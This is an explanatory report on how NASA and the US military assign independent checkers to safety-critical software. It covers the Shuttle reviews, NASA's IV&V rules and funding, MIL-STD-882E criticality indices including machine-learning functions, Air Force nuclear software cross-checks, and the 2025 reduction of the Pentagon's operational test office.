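NASA spent roughly $100 million a year on the Shuttle's flight software, including $3.2 million on independent checking. Endeavour, which replaced Challenger, had cost about $2 billion. Leaving aside the lives of the crew, the checking would therefore have paid for itself if it reduced the annual chance of losing a Shuttle by about 1 in 625.

The committee concluded that it was impossible to assess the risk of a software accident accurately or to compare it with other risks to the Shuttle. It also held that neither a falling number of detected errors nor the absence of software accidents proved that the software was safe. One error is enough to cause an accident, and the committee saw complacency after past success as part of the reason for the Challenger disaster. It considered the errors that only Intermetrics had caught to be better evidence, and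 described the checking as low-cost insurance.

Independent verification also had benefits that were harder to measure. The committee admired the teamwork among NASA and its contractors but thought that a culture of consensus could silence someone with an awkward concern, though it had found no instance of this. It also expected experienced staff to leave for newer projects just as NASA was making larger changes to the software. The two latest updates had each changed about 5 percent of the code, more than twice as much as any earlier one.

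NASA proposed instead that the Johnson office take over some of the work. NASA employees would have checked that the developers followed their procedures but would not have examined the software itself. The Shuttle program argued that its existing "embedded" checking, meaning everything that NASA and the developers did without Intermetrics, was adequate. The committee disagreed and recommended that NASA keep the outside checkers, and that it not move their work elsewhere in the agency until the new team had comparable expertise. IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the software.

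IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected when the committee said the Shuttle's process was inadequate without independent checking. Each said the evidence did not justify this conclusion about its own part of the work. The committee replied that it had meant the process as a whole and called their reaction parochial. The errors between the primary and backup software fit the same pattern, since each organization could do its own job well and still leave a gap between its work and the others'.

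### What NASA changed

NASA agreed to make the outside checkers a permanent part of the Shuttle program, but the National Research Council noted in 1993 that they still reported to the program office. Several earlier reviews had recommended putting responsibility for the checkers outside the program, and the Council repeated that advice.

GAO's online record of its audit, *Space Shuttle* (1991), nevertheless lists as implemented the recommendation to take the checkers out of the program's control. According to the record, NASA published requirements for checking flight software in November 1991 and made safety and quality staff responsible for monitoring compliance. Those steps may have been useful, but they did not change whom Intermetrics worked for.

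NASA had not applied the lesson to its next big project, the space station, either. GAO's *Space Station* (June 1992) reported that NASA had no independent verification and validation of the station's critical flight software, though it planned to start developing that software soon.

Congress, meanwhile, had required NASA in the agency's 1992 budget law to give West Virginia University $10 million for a facility to house independent checkers. NASA awarded the grant in January 1992, the month the Shuttle committee convened, and the building in Fairmont, West Virginia, was finished in May 1994. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), NASA's Office of Safety and Mission Assurance is responsible for the program that operates there. The checkers therefore belong to an organization outside the projects they examine, as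 the Shuttle's reviewers had wanted.

By May 2014, 273 people worked on the program. Most of them were contractors, and 44 were civil servants.

### Which missions must have independent checkers

For years, NASA chose projects for independent checking case by case. An Inspector General's audit, summarized in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003), found that NASA had not effectively ensured that it assessed every relevant project. In 2012, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel recommended a fixed standard for how critical a project must be before it needs independent checkers. The panel also recommended that if NASA could not pay for the checkers, a specific person should have to accept and document the risk.

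NASA adopted such a standard. NASA's *SWE-141*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, sets out the current rule:

| Type of mission | Does it need independent verification and validation? |
|---|---|
| Human spaceflight | Yes |
| Life-cycle cost above $1 billion | Yes |
| Significant radioactive material on board | Yes |
| Life-cycle cost above $250 million, up to $1 billion | Yes, if the payload is Class A or Class B |
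| Life-cycle cost up to $250 million, but high priority | Yes, if the payload is Class A or Class B |
| Any other mission | Only if NASA selects it individually |

The handbook takes the cost figures from edition E of NASA's rules for managing spaceflight projects, and later editions may set different ones. A cheaper mission can be high priority because it is important to NASA, involves foreign partners or uses untested technology.

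The payload classes describe how much risk NASA will tolerate. An earlier version of NASA's *SWE-141* explains that Class A payloads have very high national significance and typically have to last more than five years with no chance of a second flight. NASA takes all practical measures to minimize the risk to them. Class B payloads typically last two to five years, and NASA accepts minor compromises.

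These criteria mostly measure what NASA would lose if the mission failed. They largely leave out how likely the software is to fail, although untested technology can raise a cheaper mission's priority. This makes the rule easy to apply, because project managers know the budget and whether the mission carries astronauts long before anyone can estimate the likelihood of a software error. NASA wants the checkers to start early, at the first major decision on whether to keep funding the project, or by the review of the system's requirements if there is no such decision.

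Cost, however, is a crude proxy for the harm that software can do. A low-cost satellite with intricate control software may get no independent checkers, while a billion-dollar mission with simple software must have them. NASA can correct for this by adding missions individually. Under the previous edition of the rule, the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance chose which missions to add. The current edition gives that choice to the associate administrator in charge of the directorate that runs the mission. The handbook indicates that the safety chief can still require independent checking in some cases, but the change gives more of the initiative to an official who also has to worry about the mission's budget and schedule.

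### Choosing what to examine within a mission

A mission that qualifies does not get a full examination of all its software. NASA's *8.06*, another handbook entry, explains that development teams are orders of magnitude larger than independent teams. The independent teams therefore have to choose what to examine.

NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) sets out the rules for this choice. The checkers list what the software has to do and assess, for each item, how badly a failure could affect safety or the mission's success and how likely the software is to contain hidden defects. On a Mars lander, for example, they might rank the landing sequence near the top and photo compression near the bottom. They check higher-priority items more rigorously. They revise the list as they learn more, a practice NASA calls "Follow The Risk".

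IEEE 1012 also combines severity and likelihood, but its matrix grades the likelihood of the operating state in which an error would matter, while NASA grades the probability that an error exists. New or complicated code would rank higher under NASA's approach even if the dangerous state were rare, which seems wise given Hecht's findings about the Shuttle.

NASA also has no table of required tasks for each level. The checkers record their choices in a plan for each mission, including any requirements they intend to apply only in part. This is more flexible than IEEE's minimum list, but the result depends more on the checkers' judgment and on how free they are to use it.

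The standard is somewhat inconsistent about that freedom, granting the checkers managerial independence but requiring them to negotiate their plan with the project. The project's safety authority must agree to the plan, and the project's managers may monitor and audit the checkers' work. Some negotiation is unavoidable, since the checkers need documents and access from the developers. But a project manager who wants to keep the checkers away from a particular component can use the negotiation to argue for that. Unlike Intermetrics, though, the checkers do not depend on that manager for their pay.

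### When the money runs out

NASA pays for independent checking from a budget separate from the projects' own. NASA's *SWE-223*, the handbook entry on exceptions to the rule, explains that this protects the checkers from financial pressure to do less. An advisory board reviews the program's scope each year. NASA requires missions to use the Katherine Johnson facility in Fairmont unless it approves another provider.

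A separate budget can still be too small. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that in fiscal year 2014, NASA identified 17 projects that needed independent checking but could afford to check only 13. NASA had spent $37.5 million on the program the year before, a third of it on running the facility and the program. Budget plans at the time would cut the total to $31 million a year from 2015 through 2018. Because the running costs would hardly change, the money for the checking itself would fall from $25.2 million in 2013 to $18 million in 2018.

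Part of the problem was the cost of the building, which NASA had given to a nonprofit affiliate of the university. The affiliate was supposed to pay for upkeep, but NASA agreed in 1993 to cover those costs and paid about $82.8 million over 20 years. In 2010 it paid $993,000 to replace the roof, though it did not own the building. The auditors estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years and spend it on more checking. NASA agreed to study the alternatives.

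Under the current rule, a project that qualifies for independent checking but gets no money from the program can either pay for the checkers itself or ask for a waiver.

When a project pays for its own checkers, the technical work can continue, but the checkers become less financially independent. The project could limit this problem by paying the full amount upfront and giving up any power to reduce it. If it pays in installments and can stop at any time, the checkers are in much the same position as Intermetrics when the Shuttle program ended its search for mismatched precision.

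To get a waiver, a project must explain in writing why less checking is acceptable and what it will do instead. The safety organization at its NASA center reviews the request, the advisory board makes a recommendation, and the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance decides. Project managers cannot approve their own waivers. But the chief also oversees the verification program, which is short of money, and so may have little choice but to approve.

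In 2014, the Inspector General worried that NASA might lose track of the risks it accepted when it granted waivers for lack of money, because its revised guidance did not explicitly require projects to document the reasons. The auditors wanted each waiver's added risk entered in the agency's risk database, so that software safety specialists would consider whether the project needed other checks. NASA agreed to ensure that projects documented the risk.

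### When the developer hires the checkers

NASA sometimes lets a contractor choose an outside company to check the contractor's software. The checkers then work for the company whose product they are examining, and NASA may not hear about everything they find. NASA therefore sets up a small surveillance team to monitor the checkers.

The team reads the checkers' plan, attends their meetings with the developer and asks for copies of their results. It looks for evidence that the analysis is happening and that the findings reach the people who need them, including the NASA officials who decide how much risk to accept. It doesn't normally analyze the software itself, but it may if it sees a systematic problem with the checkers' work. It then has to negotiate access to the software with the developer.

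Surveillance is cheaper than a second full examination, and it could reveal that a developer is ignoring its checkers or withholding information from them. It is less likely to reveal that the checkers have missed a subtle error, because the people watching them have not studied the code. The arrangement makes up for some of the lost managerial independence, but the developer still controls the money.

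### Evidence of benefit since the Shuttle

NASA's later evidence is weaker than the error counts from the Shuttle. A NASA "lesson learned", summarized in the earlier version of NASA's *SWE-141*, draws on four spaceflight projects at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds many of the agency's robotic spacecraft. The project teams believed that independent checking had given them concrete benefits beyond those of their own checks. Their view is some evidence, because teams have reasons to resent outsiders who find fault with their work. But the lesson reports only the perceptions of four teams and does not measure how many failures the checkers prevented.

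The handbook also cites past failures, including the 1999 loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter to a unit-conversion error in software. NASA attributes the loss partly to a lack of comprehensive independent validation. An independent team might well have noticed that two pieces of software used different units, but if it examined only the riskiest parts, it might have spent its limited time on something else.

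The Inspector General's 2003 audit examined whether NASA's procedures gave each project the right amount of checking, and the 2014 audit examined whether the agency was using the program's money well. But a project can get all the required checking at a reasonable price without anyone knowing how much safer it has become.

Under its current rules, NASA assigns independent checkers to its most expensive missions and to those that carry people. These missions differ from the others in their complexity, their staff and how much their own developers test them, so comparing the failure rates of missions with and without checkers would be misleading. The checked missions might fail less often because of their developers' work, or more often because they are harder. A better test would compare similar projects, or would follow each error that the independent team reported and establish whether the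 developers' remaining tests would have caught it before launch.

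## US military software: rigor set by severity and degree of control

NASA's checkers estimate how likely each part of a mission's software is to contain hidden defects. The US Department of Defense considers the probability of a software failure too hard to estimate, so it rates how much control the software has over a hazard, which is easier to observe. Its safety standard for weapons and other equipment, MIL-STD-882E, combines this rating with the severity of a possible accident.

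The Department of Defense's standard, *System Safety* (2012), uses a matrix of severity and probability for hardware. According to the standard, software needs a different approach because most of it is built for a single application and has no record of past failures to count. Estimating the chance that one software function will fail is therefore "difficult at best".

The 2012 edition is still in force, with one amendment. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a Pentagon briefing, describes the amendment, Change 1, as a September 2023 update on civilian harm. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalog entry, lists it as the current version, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) cites it in May 2026 safety rules for one of its test centers. By October 2024, a joint working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend a new edition,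 MIL-STD-882F, or replace some or all of the standard with one written outside the government.

### From severity and control to a list of tasks

Engineers first rate the worst harm that an accident could cause. A rating applies if the harm meets any one of the criteria in its row. The standard has similar criteria for environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
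| **Catastrophic** | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| **Critical** | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in the hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| **Marginal** | Injury or illness that costs at least one day of work | $100,000 to $1 million |
| **Negligible** | Injury or illness that costs no work days | Less than $100,000 |

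They then place the software in one of five control categories:

1. **Autonomous**: the software controls hardware, and nothing else can reliably detect a problem and intervene before an accident.
2. **Semi-autonomous**: the software controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. This category also includes displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
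3. **Redundant fault tolerant**: the software issues commands that a person or another system has to complete, or it supplies information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
4. **Influential**: the software gives an operator information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. **No safety impact**: the software neither controls hazardous equipment nor provides information that matters for safety.

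The two ratings together determine the software criticality index. Index 1 is the most demanding, whereas in IEEE 1012 the most demanding level is 4.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
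| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index requires a minimum set of "level-of-rigor" tasks. A program that does not complete them must record a risk at the level shown in the last column.

| Index | Analyze requirements and architecture | Analyze design | Analyze code | Test for safety | Risk if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In depth | High |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | In depth | Serious |
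| 3 | Yes | No | No | In depth | Medium |
| 4 | No | No | No | Yes | Low |
| 5 | No | No | No | No | None |

Severity limits how much autonomy affects the required rigor. Software that can cause only negligible harm stays at index 4 even if it is fully autonomous. Where an accident could kill, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both get index 1, so a safety mechanism with time to intervene does not reduce the required work unless the system has enough independent safeguards for category 3.

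The matrix gives index 3 to influential software whose failure could be catastrophic, but it is hard for software to qualify, because the standard describes influential software as providing "safety-related" information, a term it reserves for accidents of marginal or negligible severity. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) treat category 3 as the safest one available when a failure could be catastrophic, so software with that potential gets at least the index 2 tasks.

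The program acquiring the system is responsible for all these tasks. An appendix suggests independent code reviews, independent tests, and independent verification and validation, but does not require them. A more demanding index therefore requires more checking, but the program may do all of it internally.

The task list is also vague. A 2017 presentation to NDIA, a defense industry association, pointed out that the list does not specify what each analysis involves or what evidence it should produce. The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) contains those details, but not in one place. The armed services responded with a separate guide, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). But *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025)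 repeats the complaint that the standard offers few specific measures for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles.

### The same software, advising and acting alone

Suppose an ammunition depot uses a slow mechanical arm to load crates onto trucks. A program examines camera images and reports whether the space around the arm is clear of people. The worst credible accident is a crushed hand, which is a permanent partial disability, so its severity is critical.

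At first, the program only advises an operator, who can see the arm through a window and decides when to start it. Pressure mats and a light barrier also stop the arm if anyone comes too close. With these safeguards, the program is in category 3 and gets index 3. Engineers must analyze its requirements and architecture and test it in depth, but they do not have to analyze its detailed design or read its code.

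The depot then decides to load trucks at night without an operator. It connects the program's output directly to the arm's motor and removes the mats and the barrier, because loose packaging keeps setting them off. Nobody has changed the code, but the program is now in category 1 and gets index 1, so engineers also have to analyze the design and the code.

The extra work could prevent an injury. Suppose the program keeps reporting its last result when the camera freezes. An operator at the window who saw a colleague walk up to the arm would ignore the word "clear" on the screen. Without the operator, the arm would start. Engineers reading the code might notice the flaw, which testers could miss if they never thought to freeze the camera.

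If the depot had kept the mats and the barrier, the program could have counted as semi-autonomous. It would then have received index 2, and nobody would have had to read the code. The depot can therefore choose to spend money on safeguards or on analysis.

Software can also gain control when engineers connect it to other systems. The Department of Defense recommends rating old software again when it becomes part of a larger combination of systems, since a program that once only informed a person may now trigger an action automatically.

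### When the work is not done

A program may skip required tasks, but it must record the gap. The program manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that an official with enough authority can accept the risk. If the depot skipped the required tasks, the gap would be a Medium risk while the software advised the operator and a High risk once it acted alone. These grades apply even if nobody has found a defect, because the standard treats missing evidence as a risk in itself.

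Completing the tasks does not eliminate the risk, because they may uncover defects. For a defect that could contribute to a catastrophic or critical accident, the appendix suggests grading the risk by how many independent safeguards remain: High if there are none, Serious if one, Medium if two, and Low if three.

The standard leaves the rank of the accepting official to separate Defense Department instructions. The Department of the Air Force rules show how this works at the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, the test center they govern:

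| Risk under MIL-STD-882E | Who must accept it | How often the center reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| High | The center's commander | Every year |
| Serious | The commander or director of the responsible group or division | Every two years |
| Medium or Low | The commander or director of the responsible squadron | Every three years |

The center is stricter about software. It treats a Serious software risk as High, so the commander has to accept unfinished work at index 2 as well as index 1.

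For Serious and High risks, the standard also requires formal agreement from a representative of the users, whose rank must match that of the official accepting the risk. When a weapon enters service, the representative comes from a command or agency designated to speak for its users. For a test, the representative comes from the command or agency responsible for the people and equipment exposed. The people building a weapon therefore can't decide alone to accept a serious risk on behalf of the soldiers who will use it. The 2012 text doesn't provide a comparable representative for civilians near the weapon.

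Formal acceptance makes someone answerable for a risk, but it sets no upper limit. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation. That official may also strongly want the system. In a table of AI safety stakeholders, Nagy and Sivapragasam describe the program manager as "pressured to meet military requirement" and therefore accepting safety risk. This is the view of weapons safety engineers, not a finding about particular programs, but it matches the incentives NASA's managers faced over the Shuttle.

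### Machine learning

The index 1 tasks depend on engineers being able to learn what software will do by analyzing its code. In machine learning, most of the behavior comes from numbers set during training, so even flawless code for running a neural network can reveal very little about what the network will do. Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that completing all the index 1 tasks for a machine learning function would likely be impossible. Testing every possible input instead would take too much computing time, even for small systems.

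Taken literally, the standard does not forbid such a system. The program would record a High risk and ask a senior official to accept it. Nagy and Sivapragasam prefer to reduce the software's control to category 3. They illustrate the problem with a fictional pair of robots that deliver hazardous packages to one person. Ordinary software steers each robot most of the way, and then an image-recognition network finds the recipient. Handing the package to the wrong person would be catastrophic. The network would get index 1 if it acted alone, but with several independent checks on the recipient's identity it could get index 2, which does not require code analysis.

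This approach avoids the impossible task, but Index 2 still requires engineers to analyze the design, which is difficult. Nagy and Sivapragasam themselves ask what such an analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

Independent safeguards may also be scarce, because in many applications the AI is the only system that examines the data. A person who sees only the AI's conclusion can approve the action without being able to tell whether the conclusion is right. People are imperfect safeguards even when they have good information. The Air Force's rules for the Arnold center put the probability of human error in safety-critical work at 0.001 to 0.1, and limit how far a safeguard that relies on a person can lower the estimated likelihood of an accident.

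Military engineers have also tried to write new tasks for machine learning. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes 14 level-of-rigor tasks that Bruce Nagy developed, covering five stages of development: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. How many tasks developers carry out depends on how much confidence they need in the AI's behavior. Each task gives them questions for judging the AI's safety and reliability. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) proposes listing the first nine tasks in a development plan, which would let the military ask for them in a contract.

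The standard itself has been slower to change. According to Green, the Air Force drafted MIL-STD-882F in January 2021 with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft had a place for an AI criticality index, but the index was unfinished.

The Pentagon has begun teaching a version of the scheme adapted for AI. In *Workforce Development* (2024), DeLuca and Vega describe an online Defense Acquisition University course that covers a criticality index for AI functions and the evidence that engineers have completed AI level-of-rigor tasks.

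The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has started to revise its software safety rules. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, reports that the command's criteria for severity, control and rigor all need adapting. The command expected to receive AI systems ranging from decision aids to systems that act on their own but let a human override them. Mutuel's safety concerns extend well beyond the code to whether the training covers hazardous situations, whether engineers remove parts of a trained model safely, and whether the units that use the system monitor it and report problems.

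These adaptations have been in use for only a few years. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a different basis for approving military AI, using a framework built on claims about the system. Their framework is closer to an assurance case than to a table of required checks.

### Accidents without a failure

A team can complete all the level-of-rigor work and still miss a mistake in the specification, like the one behind the Shuttle's rendezvous problem. Green cites safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that reliable software is not necessarily safe.

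Mutuel recommends supplementing the standard's methods with system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. Engineers begin with the losses that people want to avoid and map who or what controls each part of the operation. They then consider four ways in which a command could be dangerous:

- nobody gives it when it is needed;
- someone or something gives it when it is unsafe;
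- it comes too early, too late or out of order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

At the depot, the program might correctly report that the area is clear a second before a worker steps in from outside the camera's view. If the arm starts a moment later, the camera, the program and the motor have all worked as designed, but the command came too late to be safe. The engineers would look for causes, including where the camera was placed and how the workers were trained.

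When Army engineers applied the method to a planned family of aircraft, they found missing connections between parts of the system and developed new test cases. The Arnold center's rules tell engineers to consider the method for software and control systems. Mutuel calls it an incomplete solution, and it depends heavily on an experienced team from several disciplines. It doesn't assign a criticality index, so engineers still need another way to decide how deeply to check each piece of software.

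## Independent testers in US defense

A military program can complete every level-of-rigor task without involving anyone from outside, but for some weapons the armed forces or Congress have required separate checkers. The Navy had one laboratory write software for its Trident submarine program and another check it. The Air Force requires an outside organization to analyze software that could help set off a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, judges whether new weapons of all kinds work in realistic conditions.

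| | Trident software | Nuclear weapon software | Operational tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | A naval laboratory that did not write the software | A company or government organization separate from the developer | Pentagon staff who oversee and assess the tests |
| **Who commands the checkers** | Managers separate from the developers' | Managers separate from the developers', up to the head of a major command or agency | A director who reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress |
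| **Who pays** | The Navy, keeping the money separate from the developers' | Someone other than the developer | The Defense Department, with money from Congress |
| **Who can overrule them** | Presumably a Navy official senior to both laboratories | Air Force nuclear safety officials | The Secretary of Defense |

### Two naval laboratories

The National Academies committee that studied the Shuttle's software in the early 1990s cited Trident as an example of classical independence, the form that IEEE rates as rigorous in management, finance and technical work. The committee thought the Navy had separated the two laboratories in all three respects. Its judgment concerned lines of authority and doesn't show how many errors the second laboratory caught.

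Trident shows that checkers can be independent of a developer even when both belong to the same larger organization. But the two laboratories served a Navy that wanted its submarines at sea, and an official above them could presumably have set aside a finding.

The arrangement also meant that a second group of engineers had to learn the system. The committee noted that companies save money when they check their own software, because their staff already know it. It advised independent teams to include people who know the system or have enough related experience to learn it quickly. A permanent laboratory can probably retain such people more easily than a contractor that has to keep winning the work.

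Delay is another drawback, as the Air Force had found when its independent teams worked far from the developers. Suppose nobody has specified what the software should do if a valve sticks. If a checker notices this while sitting in on a design review, the engineers can settle the question that afternoon. If the checker instead reads the finished documents two months later, the programmers may already have guessed at an answer and built other code on it.

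But this delay comes from the checkers' distance from the work, and checkers with their own managers and budget can still attend the developers' reviews. Embedded checkers deliver findings fastest, but the committee warned that they risk "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions".

### What triggers a nuclear cross-check

The Air Force's rules for nuclear weapons keep checkers much more separate from developers. They appear in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual revised in August 2022. The manual centers on "critical signals", the commands or data that help ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. These include signals that authorize, arm, launch or release a weapon, confirm the target's location, or return the weapon to a safe state.

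How much checking a piece of software gets depends mainly on what it could do to these signals:

| Type of check | Software that typically needs it | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety cross-check analysis | Software that starts or validates a critical signal, or could wrongly alter one | An independent organization |
| Nuclear safety analysis and technical evaluation | Software that carries targeting data, supplies navigation information or tests important components | An independent organization |
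| Nuclear safety regression testing | Updated software that does not normally affect critical signals but could do so through an unexpected interaction | The developer, or an organization chosen by the program office |

Software also needs a cross-check if it shares memory with software that can affect a critical signal, or if it protects the weapon system without human involvement. Any software that needs a cross-check needs another one if it is moved to a different processor or rebuilt with different tools.

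Unlike IEEE's example matrix, these rules leave out likelihood and depend only on what the software can affect. This suits a hazard that includes sabotage. It also leaves less room for argument, because engineers can trace a signal's path more easily than they can agree on a probability.

Designers can still reduce the amount of software that needs a cross-check. Suppose a bomber's map display runs in the same memory as the program that releases its weapons. The display plays no part in releasing weapons, but it needs a cross-check because a fault in it could overwrite the release program's data. If the designers move it to a separate processor and prevent it from sending anything to the release program, the display no longer needs a cross-check. Similarly, a component that passes along an encrypted signal, but cannot read it or change it undetected, does not count as affecting the signal.

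### What the checkers must do

In a cross-check, the independent organization must show that the software performs its critical functions correctly and does nothing else that could violate nuclear safety. The second part is much harder, because a function added by a saboteur won't be on any list of required functions. The Air Force's other types of check are based on the assumption that defects are accidental. For a cross-check, the team must write its own tests to look for sabotage and protect those tests from sabotage.

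The checkers examine the source code and may not rely on the documentation alone. They run the final tests on the same hardware as the real system or on a simulation shown to be equivalent. They should also compile the code themselves and compare the result, bit for bit, with the program that the developer delivered. Otherwise, a developer could submit harmless code for review and deliver something different.

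Independent testers use the same compiler and related tools as the developer but should get them from the original supplier where possible. This protects them from a copy that someone on the development team has altered, but not from a fault in the compiler itself, which would pass the bit-for-bit comparison.

The Department of the Air Force also keeps the developer from learning how the checkers work. The checkers sign nondisclosure agreements and may not share their methods or plans. Their defect reports should not reveal which test found the defect. The developer cannot hire a former checker to work on the same program for three years, or for the length of the latest software release cycle if that is longer. These restrictions make it harder to write software that passes the tests but is unsafe, and they stop checkers from going easy on a prospective employer.

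The secrecy cuts off much of the exchange with developers that the National Academies committee valued. A programmer who learns only that a safety command sometimes fails may need days to reproduce a fault that the checkers could have demonstrated in minutes. For nuclear weapons, the Air Force evidently accepts this drawback so that a saboteur cannot prepare for the tests.

### Who can overrule the cross-check

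The program office, which manages the weapon's development, chooses the checkers. This is a weakness, because the office has a schedule to meet, and the manual's criteria for independence mostly concern whether the checkers are independent of the developer.

The Air Force Safety Center's Nuclear Weapons Safety Branch limits the program office's power. The branch must approve the choice of checkers, agree that they are independent, and approve their plan before they carry it out. The checkers send their final report directly to the branch. Ordinary defect reports must go to the program office and may also go to the branch, but signs of deliberate sabotage must go straight to the branch. The branch, or an official it delegates this to, also decides whether each defect affects safety.

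A successful cross-check supports a safety certification, which lets the software go onto the Air Force's list of certified nuclear components. If the program office later changes any software that can affect a critical signal, the program must go through certification again, and the checkers must examine every component that connects to the modified software. The Air Force does not certify partial releases. A program that cannot meet one of the manual's requirements can apply for a formal deviation.

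Continuous delivery means releasing software updates as soon as they pass automated tests. The Air Force bans it for any software that needs an independent check, because the practice relies on the developer's own testing being sufficient. The program may still update other software this way if that software can receive information from the critical software but never send any back. The independent organization must review that separation and the release process. The safety branch can then allow routine updates without certifying each one, though it may require another cross-check after enough small changes have accumulated.

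### What a cross-check costs

*Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V)* (Florence, 2012), a presentation to a defense engineering conference, describes a cross-check of the software that guided a nuclear warhead to its target. One company developed the software and another checked it. Validation alone took 12 testers and a manager two years, or about 26 person-years if they all worked full time. They built a simulated flight environment and tried to execute every branch of the code, with inputs inside and outside the permitted range.

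The team found several nuclear vulnerabilities. Florence, a team member, called the work extreme and warned that such checking can cost as much and take as long as the development itself. By comparison, NASA was spending only about 3 percent of the Shuttle's flight software budget on independent checkers at the time of the 1993 assessment. Florence's is one participant's account, and it doesn't include a dollar figure or describe the vulnerabilities.

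The expense is easier to justify for software that is small and changes rarely. If a developer released a new version every month, a two-year cross-check of the first version would still be unfinished when the twenty-fourth came out.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation focuses more on validation than verification. Operational testing is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

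Congress created the office because it worried that the military services were not testing weapons adequately and that lawmakers were not getting the information they needed (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The Senate voted 91 to 5 for it. The scandals behind the vote included the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, according to an August 2026 letter from members of the House and Senate armed services committees (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

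The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so an Army general who wants a new missile cannot order the office to approve it. Each of the office's action officers follows a set of weapons programs and assesses how the weapons perform in operational tests and in live-fire tests, which examine what happens when real munitions hit a target.

The director's reports get much of their influence from their timing. By law, the Pentagon cannot make a final decision to take a major weapon beyond low-rate production until Congress's defense committees have received the director's report on its operational tests. If tests show that a missile fails in the cold, the manufacturer can correct the design before building thousands of them.

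The law requires a report, but not a favorable one. The Secretary can decide to mass-produce a weapon that the director has criticized, although Congress will know about the criticism and can refuse to pay. The office's independence therefore depends on having enough knowledgeable staff to write a report that is hard to dismiss.

### The 2025 staff cut

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink immediately. In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year.

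The order cut the office's authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30. The office had filled 106 of the 126, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days and chose an official from the Navy's own testing organization to run the office, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

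Hegseth later defended a similar trade-off across the whole Pentagon. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The argument is that troops are in danger while they wait years for a thoroughly tested weapon. That can be true, but without that testing, the troops may be the ones who find out whether the new weapon works.

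The order to cut most of the office's staff may have had another motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the office's plan to carry out its oversight role in testing the Golden Dome missile defense system had at least partly triggered the order.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". Former senior defense officials accepted that it might speed up weapons delivery but feared losing an "honest broker", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

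### The effects by 2026

The most complete evidence comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit conducted from January to June 2026. By January, the office had recovered to 45 authorized civilian positions, but unevenly. The land warfare group had fallen from 19 positions to 4 and was back to only 5, while the cyber group had fallen from 10 to 5 and was back to 9.

The number of weapons programs that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The staff cut does not explain the whole decline, because some programs had finished testing, merged with others or ended. In other cases, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and having only a third of its former staff gave it an obvious reason to decide that.

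Although the office had fewer programs to cover, action officers told GAO that they each had more work, work in areas they did not know well, or both. They reported a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare and said the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. These are the views of people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO did not confirm any case of a defective weapon reaching troops. But such a case could take years to discover, and the office now has fewer people to notice it.

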